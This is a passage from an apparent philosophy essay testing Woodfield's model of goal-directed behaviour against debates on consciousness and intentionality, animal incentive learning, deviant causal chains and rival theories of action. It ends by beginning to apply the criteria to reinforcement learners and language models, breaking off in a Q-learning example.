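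But the cook is a conscious person who could easily say why he added the spice. He is unaware of his goal while pursuing it, like the driver who changes gear without thinking of getting home. This does not show that a creature that was never conscious could have a goal. That conclusion requires the premise that desires and beliefs are nothing more than states with a certain causal role.

The main reason to accept this premise is that we attribute desires in order to explain what people do. Suppose a second cook has states that do exactly what the first cook's states do, but he feels nothing. He too adds spice, tastes the stew and adds more if it is bland. Saying that he wants to improve the taste explains his behaviour as well as it explains the first cook's. Kim went further and said that we cannot deny intentional states to creatures whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. The argument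 does not need this stronger claim, and Woodfield should not accept it, because it would seem to imply that the noughts-and-crosses machine with its stored list wants to win. Opponents of the premise have to show that the second cook's states, however well organised, are not about the taste of the stew.

### Searle's principle

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) that every unconscious state that is about something must in principle be accessible to consciousness. He was criticizing cognitive scientists' practice of explaining mental abilities by unconscious states that nobody could ever become conscious of.

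His argument depends on what he called *aspectual shape*, which is the way a state represents its object under some aspects and not others. A woman may want to meet her new neighbour without wanting to meet the author of her favourite novel, even if they are the same person. Kurthen and Linke, in *The ontology of aspectual shape*, summarise the argument, which we can set out in steps:

1. Every state that is really about something has an aspectual shape.
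2. Facts that an outside observer can describe, such as facts about neurons, do not explain what this shape consists in.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, it consists only of such facts.
4. So an unconscious state can be about something only because it could become conscious.

This principle allows for unconscious desires, so Searle could accept that the cook wants to improve the stew. He would deny desires only to things that could not become conscious of them, such as thermostats.

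A functionalist will reject the premise about outside observers. The woman lingers by her building's letterboxes but ignores a poster for the novelist's next reading. If she learned that her neighbour had written the book, she would probably go to the reading too. These facts about what she does and would do seem to show which aspect matters to her, and an observer could discover them without knowing what her desire feels like.

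Even if Searle's premises are true, they may not support his conclusion. Schröder objects in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle* that a state's potential to become conscious does not preserve its aspectual shape the way actual consciousness does. If only consciousness gives a desire its aspectual shape, a desire that merely *could* be conscious does not yet have one, just as dough that could become bread does not yet have a crust.

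Searle's answer was that an unconscious mental state just is a disposition to produce a conscious one. But Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that this makes it impossible for unconscious mental states to cause behaviour. Suppose that the woman has not admitted to herself that she wants to meet her neighbour. If her desire explains why she lingers by the letterboxes, something in her must already be directed at him as her neighbour and not as a novelist. If her brain contains such a state, facts about her brain can give a desire its aspectual shape after all. If it does not, her particular desire does not explain her behaviour. This is a serious problem for combining Searle's principle with Woodfield's model, because Woodfield says that people act *because* of their desires. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle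 and the classificatory scheme of reality*, concludes more broadly that Searle has no coherent account of unconscious mental states.

It is also hard to say what "accessible in principle" excludes. English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", but most have never noticed the rule. A linguist can tell them what it is, which seems to make it accessible. Searle would distinguish being conscious of the *rule* from being conscious in the *state* that makes people follow it. Schröder thinks this distinction does not do what Searle needs. The distinction does seem real, since reading about the rule in a grammar book is not the same as experiencing whatever puts the words in order. But we would then need some way to tell which brain states could become conscious, and the principle doesn't provide one.

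### Aboutness that comes from experience

Some philosophers hold that aboutness comes from experience. Anderson calls a theory a version of *phenomenal intentionality* if it makes actual or potential conscious experience necessary for genuine beliefs and desires, those whose content is not derived from somebody else's. On this view, marks on a page and a computer's internal states are about something only because people interpret them.

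The main argument is that a desire has a fairly definite object, but causal facts never single one out, because many different descriptions fit them equally well. W. V. O. Quine, who was sympathetic to a behavioural approach, gave the classic example of a speaker who says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the speaker's behaviour would be the same. If experience is the only other thing that could settle what a desire is for, a creature without experience has no definite desires.

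Anderson develops this problem with a robot called Robby, who is not conscious but meets all the functional conditions for having beliefs and desires. Robby's job is to find a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. When the market for C1 collapses, his owner moves him to another planet, where conditions happen to make his C1 detector respond to C2, a valuable solvent. Robby now digs up C2 but says he is digging up C1. To correct this, the owner fits a cheap translation device between Robby's language centre and his voice, and another between his microphones and his language centre. Robby's inner sentences still mention C1, and he hears himself talk about C1, but everyone else hears him talk about C2.

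If the translation devices are parts of Robby, he seems to want C2. If they are attachments, he wants C1 and other people hear a mistranslation. Anderson sees no principled way to decide. He then imagines someone implanting two such translators in Sally, a kidnapped woman who believes she is at home growing flowers but is really mining C2. It would be outrageous to say that the implants had given her a desire for C2. Anderson concludes that what a state is about depends on the properties that make its owner an object of moral concern, such as the capacity for pleasure and pain.

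Sally's case is persuasive, but we can explain it without appealing to her experience. She has thousands of other beliefs about flowers, and she would stop work in horror if she found out what she was doing. Robby's desire for C1 is also connected with other states, including the aim of supplying the world with medicine. If such connections show what Sally wants, they also give us some reason to say Robby wants C1.

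Experience also seems unlikely to solve Quine's problem. A rabbit looks the same as a collection of undetached rabbit parts. A defender would have to say that *thinking* of a rabbit feels different from thinking of its parts, which is controversial and hard to check. Some desires may be indefinite. The experiments on rats did not establish whether the rats wanted sugar or nourishment, and there may be no precise answer even if rats are conscious. If experience does not remove this indefiniteness, it is unfair to count it against functional accounts alone.

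### Goals that people do not notice

Psychologists have tried to show experimentally that people can pursue goals without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites *The Automated Will* (2001), in which Bargh and colleagues gave people goals by *priming*, or exposing them to related words in what seemed to be an unrelated task. In one experiment, participants first did a word-search puzzle, which for some contained words such as "strive" and "succeed". All the participants then made words out of letter tiles, and a voice over an intercom told them to stop. A hidden camera showed that more than half of those who had seen the achievement words kept going, compared with fewer than a quarter of the others.

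This literature has replicated poorly. Harris and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated the procedure with which Bargh's group had found that achievement words improve performance on a later task. With 98 participants they found no improvement, and the primed group did slightly worse. They tried again with 66 participants and a five-minute delay, which was supposed to strengthen the effect, and again found no effect.

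On the other hand, Weingarten and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, combined 352 results from 133 studies and found that words people encountered incidentally had an average effect on behaviour of about 0.35 standard deviations. If the real effect is that small, an experiment with 98 people in two equal groups has only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting it. The two failures therefore don't show that there is no effect, though they make the large differences in the original experiments hard to believe. Weingarten's group found little sign that journals had favoured positive results, but such a bias is difficult to rule out in a field with so many small studies.

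Even a reliable effect would not show that the goal was unconscious, because the experimenters had told everyone to make words. A participant who had seen "strive" might have felt eager to do well, and known it, without realising where the eagerness came from. Not knowing the cause of a desire is different from being unaware of the desire, and both are different from having a desire that involves no experience.

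The Encyclopedia also reports the suggestion that people carry out most of their actions automatically, but argues that most automatic actions are routines that serve a larger goal, as changing gear does. Woodfield can accept this, as long as the desire for the larger goal still sustains the routines.

Similar doubts apply to Benjamin Libet's 1985 experiment. He asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge, and recorded their brain activity. A characteristic signal began about 350 milliseconds before they reported feeling the urge, and Libet concluded that they had not consciously initiated the movement. Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that random fluctuations in brain activity determine when people move if they have no reason to prefer one moment to another. The participants had also agreed beforehand to make the movement, and they knew why they were doing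 it. The experiment therefore challenges, at most, the role of the belief that the time is right in Woodfield's full analysis, not the role of the desire for the goal.

### Acting on what one cannot see

People with certain kinds of brain damage can use visual information they say they do not have. The best-known case is D.B., a patient whom Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described in 1974. Surgeons had removed part of his right visual cortex, and he said he saw nothing in a large area to his left. When the experimenters persuaded him to guess, he pointed close to where a light had been and could usually tell an X from an O. He was surprised to learn how well he had done. Weiskrantz named this ability *blindsight*.

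Healthy people also respond to things they do not notice. In 1986, Goodale, Pélisson and Prablanc asked people to reach for a light, and on some trials moved it a few centimetres further away while the person's eyes were moving. The participants could not tell that the light had moved, but their hands still went to its new position.

Here the unseen information seems to affect how people do something, not what they are trying to do. The participants consciously meant to touch the light, and D.B. meant to point at a light. These cases count against a theory that requires every state that guides an action to be conscious, but Woodfield never claimed that they all must be.

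A harder case is T.N., a man whom Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described in 2008. Two strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain, and he normally walked with a cane. He walked down a corridor without it and stepped around boxes and other objects, although he reported no experience of seeing them. If he turned aside in order to avoid the boxes, as it is natural to say, he had a subsidiary goal that depended on something like an unconscious belief about where they were. But T.N. was conscious and did not want to bump into things, so he is at best an example of an unconscious belief combined with an ordinary standing desire. One could also treat his turning aside as a reflex that happened to suit his purposes.

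There is also some doubt that these patients lack visual experience. *Only mammals and birds are sentient* compares D.B. with people whose surgeons have cut the connections between the two halves of their brain. Such a patient may deny seeing an object but write down its name, perhaps because one half of the brain has experiences that the other half cannot report. The comparison is loose, since D.B.'s surgeons did not separate the halves of his brain. But a person can have an experience without reporting it. In 2021 the philosopher Ian Phillips argued that people with blindsight do see, though very poorly, and hesitate to call it seeing. D.B. sometimes said he had a feeling that something was there.

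### Rats that have to taste the sugar again

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine offer a different kind of evidence in "Hedonics", their chapter of *Pleasures of the Brain*. The chapter begins with a holiday in Palermo, where Dickinson ate and enjoyed a watermelon, then was violently sick that evening from too much red wine. A couple of days later he was thirsty and went back to the market for another watermelon, but found it disgusting when he tasted it. His body had already acquired an aversion to watermelon, but he kept wanting it until he experienced the disgust.

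Dickinson and Balleine recreated this with thirsty rats. In a single session, the rats learned to press a lever for sugar water, which they had never tasted before. The experimenters then injected them with a mild toxin that upset their stomachs. Some of the rats tasted the sugar water again in a separate cage. Later, all the rats had access to the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. In a further experiment, some rats received ondansetron, a drug that prevents nausea, before they tasted the sugar water again.

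| Treatment of rats that had been ill | Pressing in the test |
|---|---|
| No second taste | Unaffected by the illness |
| Second taste | Much reduced |
| Second taste with the anti-nausea drug | Reduced less |

These results fit the earlier outcome devaluation experiments, because Adams and Dickinson had kept pairing the food with illness until the rats refused it. The rats therefore had many chances to discover that they no longer liked the food. Dickinson and Balleine call discovering this *incentive learning*.

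The same thing happens when rats become more hungry instead of less. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a new food, either protein pellets or a starchy solution. When he later deprived some of them of food, they pressed no more than the others. Hunger increased their pressing only if they had already eaten the food while hungry. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, list similar results for warmth, sexual rewards and the effects of drugs. Making food more pleasant also increases pressing. Rats that ate a food after a dose of midazolam, a sedative that strengthens their positive reactions to tastes, later pressed more for it than rats that had eaten it without the drug.

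*Animal emotion* notes that nobody had repeated these experiments in animals other than rats, but *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports incentive learning in mice. The groups were small, with five to 11 mice each, and some differences were only borderline significant.

Dickinson and Balleine explain these findings by supposing that a rat has two systems. One consists of reflexes, such as gaping at a nasty taste, and responds directly to illness and hunger. The other works out how to get what the rat wants, but neither illness nor hunger affects it directly. Something must therefore carry information from the reflexes to the rat's desires, and they propose that conscious feeling does this. On their account, the rat stops wanting the sugar water because it feels sick when it tastes it.

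The experiments are good evidence that goal values change through contact with the outcome, but much weaker evidence that the contact has to be conscious. Ondansetron reduces the rat's gaping as well as whatever nausea it feels, so we cannot tell whether the feeling or some unfelt signal connected with the gaping changes the desire. Dickinson and Balleine concede that evolution could have used a link without consciousness, like a factory device that converts the pressure in a tank into a number for a computer, and claim only that it did not. Burton and Balleine are more cautious. They attribute the change to "emotional feedback" and list the control of conscious states among the open questions.

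A rival reading is that the rat simply stores a value for each outcome in each bodily state and updates it on tasting. *On the origin of the reward function* describes such values as numbers that depend partly on what an animal has learned about its hunger. Calculating with them does not obviously require experience. Some researchers on pleasure also define "liking" as a reaction that may or may not be conscious, and cite evidence that images shown too briefly for people to notice can affect their behaviour without changing how they say they feel. Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness*, observe that the pursuit of goals and pleasure makes most behaviour seem mainly under conscious control. The evidence from unnoticed images is a reason to doubt that it is.

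*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes a result that seems to contradict Dickinson and Balleine's. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a metal stick appeared, they would get a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. They then injected the rats with chemicals that produce a severe need for salt. The next time the stick appeared, no salt water came, but the rats went straight to the stick and gnawed it without needing to taste the salt again first.

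Burton and Balleine's theory can accommodate this, because they think bodily needs directly affect reactions to a signal but not actions such as pressing a lever. The rats in the salt experiment had never had to do anything to get salt, so their behaviour may have been more like that of the pigeons that pecked at a signal for food. But if the rats approached the stick because they wanted salt, their desire changed without any experience of salt in their new state, and incentive learning would be only one way for desires to change.

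When the experimenters gave rats ondansetron during the final test, instead of when they tasted the sugar water again, the drug did not change how much they pressed. Dickinson and Balleine infer that by then the rat has stored a value that involves no feeling. So even if the rat's desire changes because it feels sick, it need not feel anything about the sugar water while pursuing or avoiding it.

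### What each view implies for Woodfield's model

If functional accounts of desire and belief are right, nothing in Woodfield's analysis requires consciousness. An insect or a machine with states that functioned as desires and beliefs would satisfy even his core concept, without an analogy. The analogical extension would then apply to systems whose states perform only some of the functions of desires and beliefs, such as the young zebra finch.

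On Searle's view, Peter can want to be cured while he is asleep, because he could become conscious of this desire. The view also implies that no state of a system incapable of consciousness could be about an outcome. Theories of phenomenal intentionality have the same implication. If these views are right, Woodfield has to either limit goals to creatures that can be conscious or accept analogues of desire that are not about anything, in which case the thermostat would again count as goal-directed. They are therefore a much bigger problem for his broader concept than for his core concept.

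Dickinson and Balleine's theory doesn't require him to make this choice. It is about how animals evolved rather than what a desire is, and it allows that a different sort of system could give its goals value without feeling anything.

We cannot decide between the philosophical views from behaviour alone. Suppose two rats pressed the lever and stopped pressing it in exactly the same circumstances, because their inner states had the same causal roles, but only one rat felt anything. A functionalist would say that both rats wanted sugar, while a defender of phenomenal intentionality would say that only the conscious one did, but both would predict the same behaviour. Spoken reports don't help either, since Robby says that he loves mining. Brain research may one day show which animals are conscious, but this would not settle whether an animal *without* consciousness could have desires, because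 that depends on what it takes for a state to be about something.

Recent work on the moral status of AI systems also leaves this question open. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin treats the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad as arguably sufficient for moral status, and possibly necessary. That is compatible with either view of belief and desire. He starts from the idea that such experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. Even if he is right, it does not follow that every state representing something as to be obtained is conscious.

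## What the model misses and overstates in human action

Woodfield's model fits an adult human better than a rat or a bacterium, but philosophers have found problems with it even for humans. Peter has desires and beliefs, can usually say what they are, and clearly takes his antibiotic for a purpose. But a desire and a belief can cause a movement by accident, and some philosophers think that even when the causation isn't accidental, the model leaves out the person's role in acting. People also do things on purpose without seeming to pursue any end. A few philosophers deny that "in order to" refers to inner causes at all.

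Most of these arguments are against Davidson's theory, which says that an action is deliberate if beliefs and desires that make sense of it cause it in the right way. They usually apply to Woodfield too, but some don't, because his question was slightly different. He was asking what makes it true that someone did something *in order to* bring about an outcome.

### The climber who lets go

In 1973 Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. *On deviant causal chains* (2009) quotes Davidson as saying that this desire and belief "might so unnerve him as to cause him to loosen his hold". He would then loosen his hold because of the desire and belief, but not in order to save himself.

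The simple analysis gets this case wrong. The full analysis, as Quilici Gonzales and colleagues report it, seems to get it right, because it requires the climber to want to loosen his hold, and the thought of being rid of the man may have unnerved him before he had that desire. However, Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, points out that the climber could instead lose control after forming the intention. He decides to let go now, but horror at what he is about to do weakens his fingers before he can open them. He wants to be rid of the man, therefore wants to loosen his hold, and believes that the time is right. Only the requirement that an inner state *control* the loosening can exclude this case.

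It does seem to exclude him, since his fingers were out of control. But Keil, following the philosopher John Bishop, objects that a causal theory can't use the word "control" without explaining it. Controlling one's hand is already a way of acting, and the theory was supposed to explain action.

Myles Brand suggested that the mental state must cause the movement directly, leaving no gap in which nervousness could interfere. Keil replies that this excludes many ordinary actions, because a gap often separates the mental state from the movement. Alfred Mele imagined agents built so that any interference with normal guidance shuts down the system that moves their muscles. The climber's problem could not arise for them, but Mele leaves open whether people are built like this.

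Bishop and Christopher Peacocke developed a more promising proposal, that the movement must depend on the *content* of the intention. If the climber had decided to let the rope out slowly, a hand under his control would have done so, whereas weak fingers would have slipped in the same way whatever he had decided. McDonnell's *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* offers a related solution based on the principle that a cause should be proportional to its effect and so include nothing irrelevant. The climber's alarm presumably loosened his grip, and an avalanche might have alarmed him just as much.

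Keil objects that this proposal goes beyond Davidson's view of causation as a relation between particular events, and that it requires knowledge the climber lacks when he makes his decision. Neither point seems to count against Woodfield. He says that people act "because" of their desires, but he does not adopt Davidson's view of causation, and a statement about someone's goal can be true because of facts that person does not know.

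In a harder case, the movement depends on the right content but somebody else produces it. Suppose Peter's arm is paralysed, and a technician reads his intentions from a brain scan and moves the arm with electrodes exactly as he wants. If a machine did the technician's job, we would probably say that Peter was taking his tablet by unusual means. If the technician could refuse, the movement looks more like something she does for him. In both cases the arm moves to cure Peter's flu, but it is unclear whether the movement is his action. Dependence on content therefore seems to explain a movement's purpose better than it explains who is acting.

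Other causal chains deviate after the person has acted. Keil quotes Ralf Stoecker's example of a clumsy man who injects himself to cure his nausea. The drug is useless, but the needle hurts so much that he vomits, which settles his stomach. Keil thinks a scientific account of deviance could not deal with cases like this, because the man's decision produces his movement in the normal way. Nor is it enough to say that events departed from his plan, since plans leave out most details and almost nothing happens exactly as expected. This is a serious problem for a theory of what people achieve deliberately, but Woodfield can ignore it, because the man injected himself in order to cure his nausea whether or not the nausea went away.

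### Guidance and the missing agent

In 1978 Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the pedals for a minute because he is happy with the car's speed and direction. He is still guiding the car, because he would brake or steer if he needed to. Frankfurt's account helps Woodfield, who needs a kind of control that does not involve continuous correction.

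Frankfurt thought that a spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when somebody moves them with strings. Guidance therefore doesn't require self-reflection. But mechanisms in the body also guide the widening of a person's pupils in the dark, and the person doesn't do this. Frankfurt needs to distinguish guidance by the creature from guidance by one of its parts, much as Burge does. Woodfield's full analysis has a similar gap, because it requires that an inner state control the taking of the tablet, but not that Peter control it.

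David Velleman argued in 1992 that this gap is serious. *Agency and Alienation* quotes him describing the problem as that "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him into sharper and sharper replies, and they part in anger. He later realises that weeks of grievances had led to a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies harsher. The resolution caused what he said, but he may feel that his resentment, rather than he himself, was speaking.

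Velleman built on Frankfurt's 1971 argument that persons differ from other agents because they care about which desires move them. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Velleman concluded that people can disown almost any desire, so no ordinary collection of desires adds up to the person's taking part in the action. He thought that one motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, is different and plays the role of the agent.

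Mele replied that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He also thought that Velleman had confused taking part badly with not taking part. This seems right about the quarrel. The man himself spoke sharply in order to end the friendship, even though he would have been ashamed of that goal if he had noticed it. *Agency and Alienation* goes further than Mele and rejects the causal story that leads philosophers to look for an agent among mental states. But Woodfield does not have to look for one, because Peter is the agent, and his desires and beliefs help to explain what he does.

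### Plans that stay settled

Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is a distinct state, which no combination of desires and beliefs can replace. Suppose Ana wants to visit her sister on Saturday and also wants to go to a concert that evening, but can't do both. She is undecided at first, then decides on the visit. She may still want to hear the concert as much as ever, but she now buys a train ticket, asks her sister what to bring, and turns down a friend's invitation to the concert without reconsidering. It wasn't irrational for her to want both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both when she knew she couldn't.

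Woodfield's full analysis includes a desire to act that waits until the time is right, but it does not distinguish a desire that is merely waiting from one that Ana has decided to act on. On Monday she already wanted to take the train on Saturday, and she also wanted to go to the concert. Woodfield could say that the stronger desire will control her behaviour on Saturday, but this doesn't explain why she stops deliberating on Tuesday.

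Bratman therefore seems to be right that intentions are distinct from desires and beliefs. This is only a small problem for Woodfield's account of what Ana's behaviour is for. She buys the ticket in order to visit her sister, and her desire for the visit and her belief about the train still help to explain why she buys it. Woodfield could simply add an intention to the chain.

Goals that people have before they act on them are more of a problem for Woodfield's analysis, which covers only the goals of behaviour. If Ana says that her goal for next year is to learn Greek, she means more than that she wants to, since many people want to learn Greek without having it as a goal. Having a goal in this everyday sense seems to require an intention, or at least some commitment. A rat probably has no such goals, but that is no reason to deny that it presses a lever to get sugar.

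Bratman later used plans to answer Velleman. A person can have policies about which desires to treat as reasons, such as a policy of not acting on old grudges. Bratman thinks such policies represent the person's own standpoint because they help to unify the person's life over time. If the man in the quarrel had this policy, we could say what was wrong with his behaviour without saying that he took no part in it.

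### Acting for no further end

Rosalind Hursthouse argued in 1991 that some deliberate actions have no suitable desire and belief to explain them. *Emotional Actions Without Goals* lists some of her examples, including ruffling a child's hair out of affection, kicking a door that won't shut, and rolling around in a dead spouse's clothes. She called a deliberate action *arational* if the person does not do it for a reason and would not have done it without being in the grip of an emotion.

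Another of her examples is a woman who hates someone and gouges out the eyes in that person's portrait. She does it on purpose, and may do it with great care. If her goal is to hurt the person, Woodfield's model requires her to believe that damaging the picture will contribute to hurting them, but she probably doesn't believe this.

Humeans, who hold that desires and beliefs explain all such actions, can reply that the woman wants to gouge out the eyes *in the picture* and believes that pushing scissors through the canvas will do it. This explanation is informative because it also covers what she will do if the scissors are blunt. She will fetch a knife in order to gouge out the eyes, so her behaviour has a goal even if that goal serves nothing further.

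The reply is much weaker when someone jumps for joy. She may want to jump and believe that pushing off with her legs is a way of jumping, but this adds almost nothing to saying that she jumped on purpose. The same difficulty arises with people who whistle while they work.

A Humean could instead look for a further end, such as relieving one's feelings. Some people kick a cushion to calm down, but the woman with the scissors might angrily refuse a pill that would calm her just as well. A more plausible suggestion is that she wants to express her hatred. People sometimes act to express something, as when mourners wear black. However, a smile expresses pleasure even though people don't smile for that purpose, so the fact that an action expresses an emotion does not show that expressing it was the goal.

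Scarantino and Nielsen argue in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* that the Humean replies, including those of Michael Smith and Peter Goldie, fail. They think a belief and a desire are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause an emotional action. On their view, some arational actions are really means to an end, while others resemble the displacement behaviour of animals whose motives conflict or are blocked. A gull torn between attacking a rival and fleeing, for example, may pull up grass. Perhaps an employee who kicks a filing cabinet because he dare not shout at his manager is doing something similar. *Emotional Actions Without Goals* adds that an agent can organise behaviour, and so act, without a coherent grasp of its aim.

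If kicking the cabinet has no goal, Woodfield's analysis can still be correct, because it would rightly imply that the employee didn't kick the cabinet in order to bring anything about. The example counts against the idea that every *action* has a goal. It doesn't show that something could be an agent without ever having goals, since the employee has many other goals.

Idle habits raise similar doubts. In *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions* (2008), the philosopher Maria Alvarez says that whether people doodle deliberately while on the phone is largely a matter of definition. They usually do if "deliberate" means "knowing and voluntary", but not if it means "done for a reason". She contrasts them with someone at a lecture who can't stop wanting to remove a loose thread from the jacket of the person in front. If he finally removes it so that he can concentrate, he has a further goal,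 which the doodler lacks.

Skilled activity is a problem for the full analysis in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that explaining something like jazz improvisation by mental representations would require an implausible number of very specific states. A pianist who plays ten notes a second would need a desire to play each note and a belief that it was time to play it. The usual answer is that the notes, like a driver's gear changes, are routines that serve a larger goal, such as playing a good solo. This answer is convincing, and it suggests that Woodfield's extra conditions, which fit the solo better than the individual notes, are too strict if they apply to every movement.

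### Sehon's alternative to causes

Walden's *Teleological Realism*, a review of Scott Sehon's 2005 book of the same name, uses the example of Telemachus, who travels to Sparta in order to find his father, Odysseus. Sehon accepts that Telemachus has beliefs and desires but denies that they cause his journey. In his view, they help us work out Telemachus's goal, and the goal explains what he does. According to Walden, Sehon thinks we should look for a goal that the journey is well suited to achieve, given what Telemachus believes and wants, and that is the most valuable goal the journey could have.

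On Sehon's view, saying that Telemachus went to Sparta in order to find his father implies two claims about what would have happened, other things being equal:

- If he had not had the goal of finding his father, he would not have gone to Sparta.
- If finding his father had required going to Troy instead, he would have gone to Troy.

Sehon thinks a causal explanation implies a claim like the one about not going, with a desire in place of the goal, but no claim like the one about Troy. His proposal handles the climber well. If getting rid of the other man had required pulling the rope twice, the unnerved climber would still have let go, but he would not have pulled it twice.

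Walden objects that we wanted to know why Telemachus went to *Sparta*, and that it does not help to learn that he would have gone anywhere. This objection seems hasty, because the claim about Troy distinguishes Telemachus from someone who went to Sparta for the food.

A better objection is that Sehon's test gives the wrong result when people are mistaken about what their goals require. Peter takes an antibiotic to cure his flu and goes to work, but the cure requires something else, perhaps just rest. Sehon could reply that "other things being equal" assumes that Peter knows what a cure requires. But then the test depends on what Peter believes, and a causal theorist can explain that he would pass it because his desire would combine with a different belief and cause different behaviour.

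Davidson's main argument for causes is that a person can have one reason for an action but perform it for another. Peter, for example, may want to cure his flu but swallow his tablet only to win a bet. Curing his flu may still be the most valuable goal that swallowing the tablet could serve, so Sehon's method of interpretation may pick the wrong goal. Sehon's claims about what Peter would have done can correct this, since Peter would have swallowed the tablet even if a cure had required something else. But this leaves open why he would have done so. The causal theorist can say that his desire to win the bet caused him to swallow it and his wish for a cure did not.

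Sehon doubts that anyone can reduce goal-direction to something more basic, and compares it to causation, which may also be impossible to define. Walden answers that we accept causation without a definition because we can't understand the world without it, and that a new primitive notion needs to be justified. People have long explained one another by their purposes, so the notion is hardly new, but Woodfield's account does seem to explain more. Walden also suspects that "Telemachus had the goal of finding his father" just means that he wanted to find him, but Ana's wish to hear the concert shows that this isn't always so.

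### Stout's appeal to facts

Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, explains action causally but looks for the causes outside the mind. "Boris returned the jacket because he could not afford it" explains what Boris did by a fact about his money. Most philosophers would say that the immediate explanation is that Boris *thought* he couldn't afford it, a move Stout calls the internalist shift. He accepts that beliefs and desires can cause actions, but denies that they provide the most basic explanation. On his view, behaviour is purposeful when it comes from a process that adapts its results to whatever it is objectively rational to do.

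Stout argues that a causal theory explains things in the wrong order. It explains purposeful activity by intentions. But he thinks what it is to have an intention depends on how the person would behave in indefinitely many hypothetical situations, so we need to understand purposeful activity before we can understand intentions. He does not rely on deviant causal chains, which he thinks a causal theory could deal with.

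The causal theorist can first reply that people act on mistaken beliefs. If Boris has misread his bank statement and can easily afford the jacket, he will still return it. Stout might treat such an error as an occasional failure of a process that normally responds to the facts. This is plausible for Boris, but less so for an alchemist who spends 30 years trying to turn lead into gold. The alchemist's behaviour is well adapted to what he believes, but hardly at all to what is objectively rational.

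Stout's point about order, which resembles Boyle and Lavin's, is harder to answer, but a state can help to cause the behaviour that defines it. A glass is fragile if it would break easily, and its fragility can help to explain why it broke. The philosopher John Hyman argues in *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) that recent work on dispositions can settle whether explanations of deliberate action are causal. If a desire is a disposition to pursue something, Woodfield can accept that we understand desires through behaviour and still say that they help to produce it.

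Stout's claim is more plausible if it is about people's *reasons*. Alvarez argues that when someone sells her car to save money, her reason for selling it is normally not her own desire but the fact that selling it will save money, which is also her reason for wanting to sell it. Woodfield can agree. His "because" explains why Peter took the antibiotic, and it doesn't require Peter to have thought about his own desires and counted them in favour of taking it.

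### Having a goal and being a full human agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action distinguishes purposeful activity, such as that of Frankfurt's spider, from deliberate action, and both from the autonomous action of self-conscious agents. A three-year-old who drags a chair to a cupboard to reach the biscuits has a goal, though she may have no policies about which desires to act on and may never have wondered whether she approves of wanting biscuits. For her to have this goal, it seems enough that something in her is about getting the biscuits and produces her behaviour in a way that depends on its content.

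Velleman's complaint therefore concerns only full human agency, as do Frankfurt's desires about desires and Bratman's policies. They describe what the child will gain as she grows up. Bratman's argument for intentions also mostly concerns full human agency, although it shows too that adopting a goal in advance takes more than a desire.

The climber is a problem for the account of goals itself, because without some requirement of control it would count the slipping of his fingers as an attempt to save himself. Sehon's and Stout's arguments also apply to goals at every level, so if either were right, Woodfield would be wrong about the child as well as about Peter.

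## Applying the criteria to artificial agents

A child who drags a chair towards the biscuits has something in her that is about getting them, but nobody can look inside her and find it. Engineers can inspect and alter the inner states of an artificial system, so it ought to be easier to discover whether it has a goal. Five kinds of system show where the criteria disagree:

- **A traditional chess program.** Programmers write rules for scoring positions. The program looks several moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the best score.
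- **A stored-value learner.** It finds out by trial and error how much reward tends to follow each action in each situation. It stores these numbers and picks the action with the highest one.
- **A planner.** It learns what each action leads to and, separately, how good each outcome is. It combines the two whenever it has to choose.
- **A language model.** It learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then usually train it further to give answers that people prefer.
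- **A language model with tools.** The same model can also search the web or run programs, read the results and decide what to do next.

The stored-value learner and the planner both use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to receive more.

### When a reward loses its value

Suppose a stored-value learner and a planner each control a simulated mouse at a fork in a maze. The left path leads to sugar, worth 10, and the right path leads to grain, worth 6. A reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its value. After plenty of training, both systems rate left at 9 and right at 5.4, and both mice go left.

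The designers then let the mice taste sugar, now worth nothing, in a separate cage. The planner updates its record of sugar's value. Back at the fork, it calculates 0.9 × 0 = 0 for left and 5.4 for right, so its mouse goes right at the first opportunity. The learner has no record that left leads to sugar, only the number 9 attached to "left", so its mouse goes left.

The learner needs new experience of the maze before it changes. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, an article in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin describes a common method of this kind, called Q-learning. After each action, the system calculates an error:

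error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the stored value of the action a that the system has just taken in situation s, and R is the reward it received. Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is the discount for delay, here 0.9. The system adds some fraction of the error to the stored value. If that fraction is a half, the learner's values at the start of each visit are as follows:

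| Visit to the fork | Going left | Eating the sugar | Going right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 5.4 | Left |
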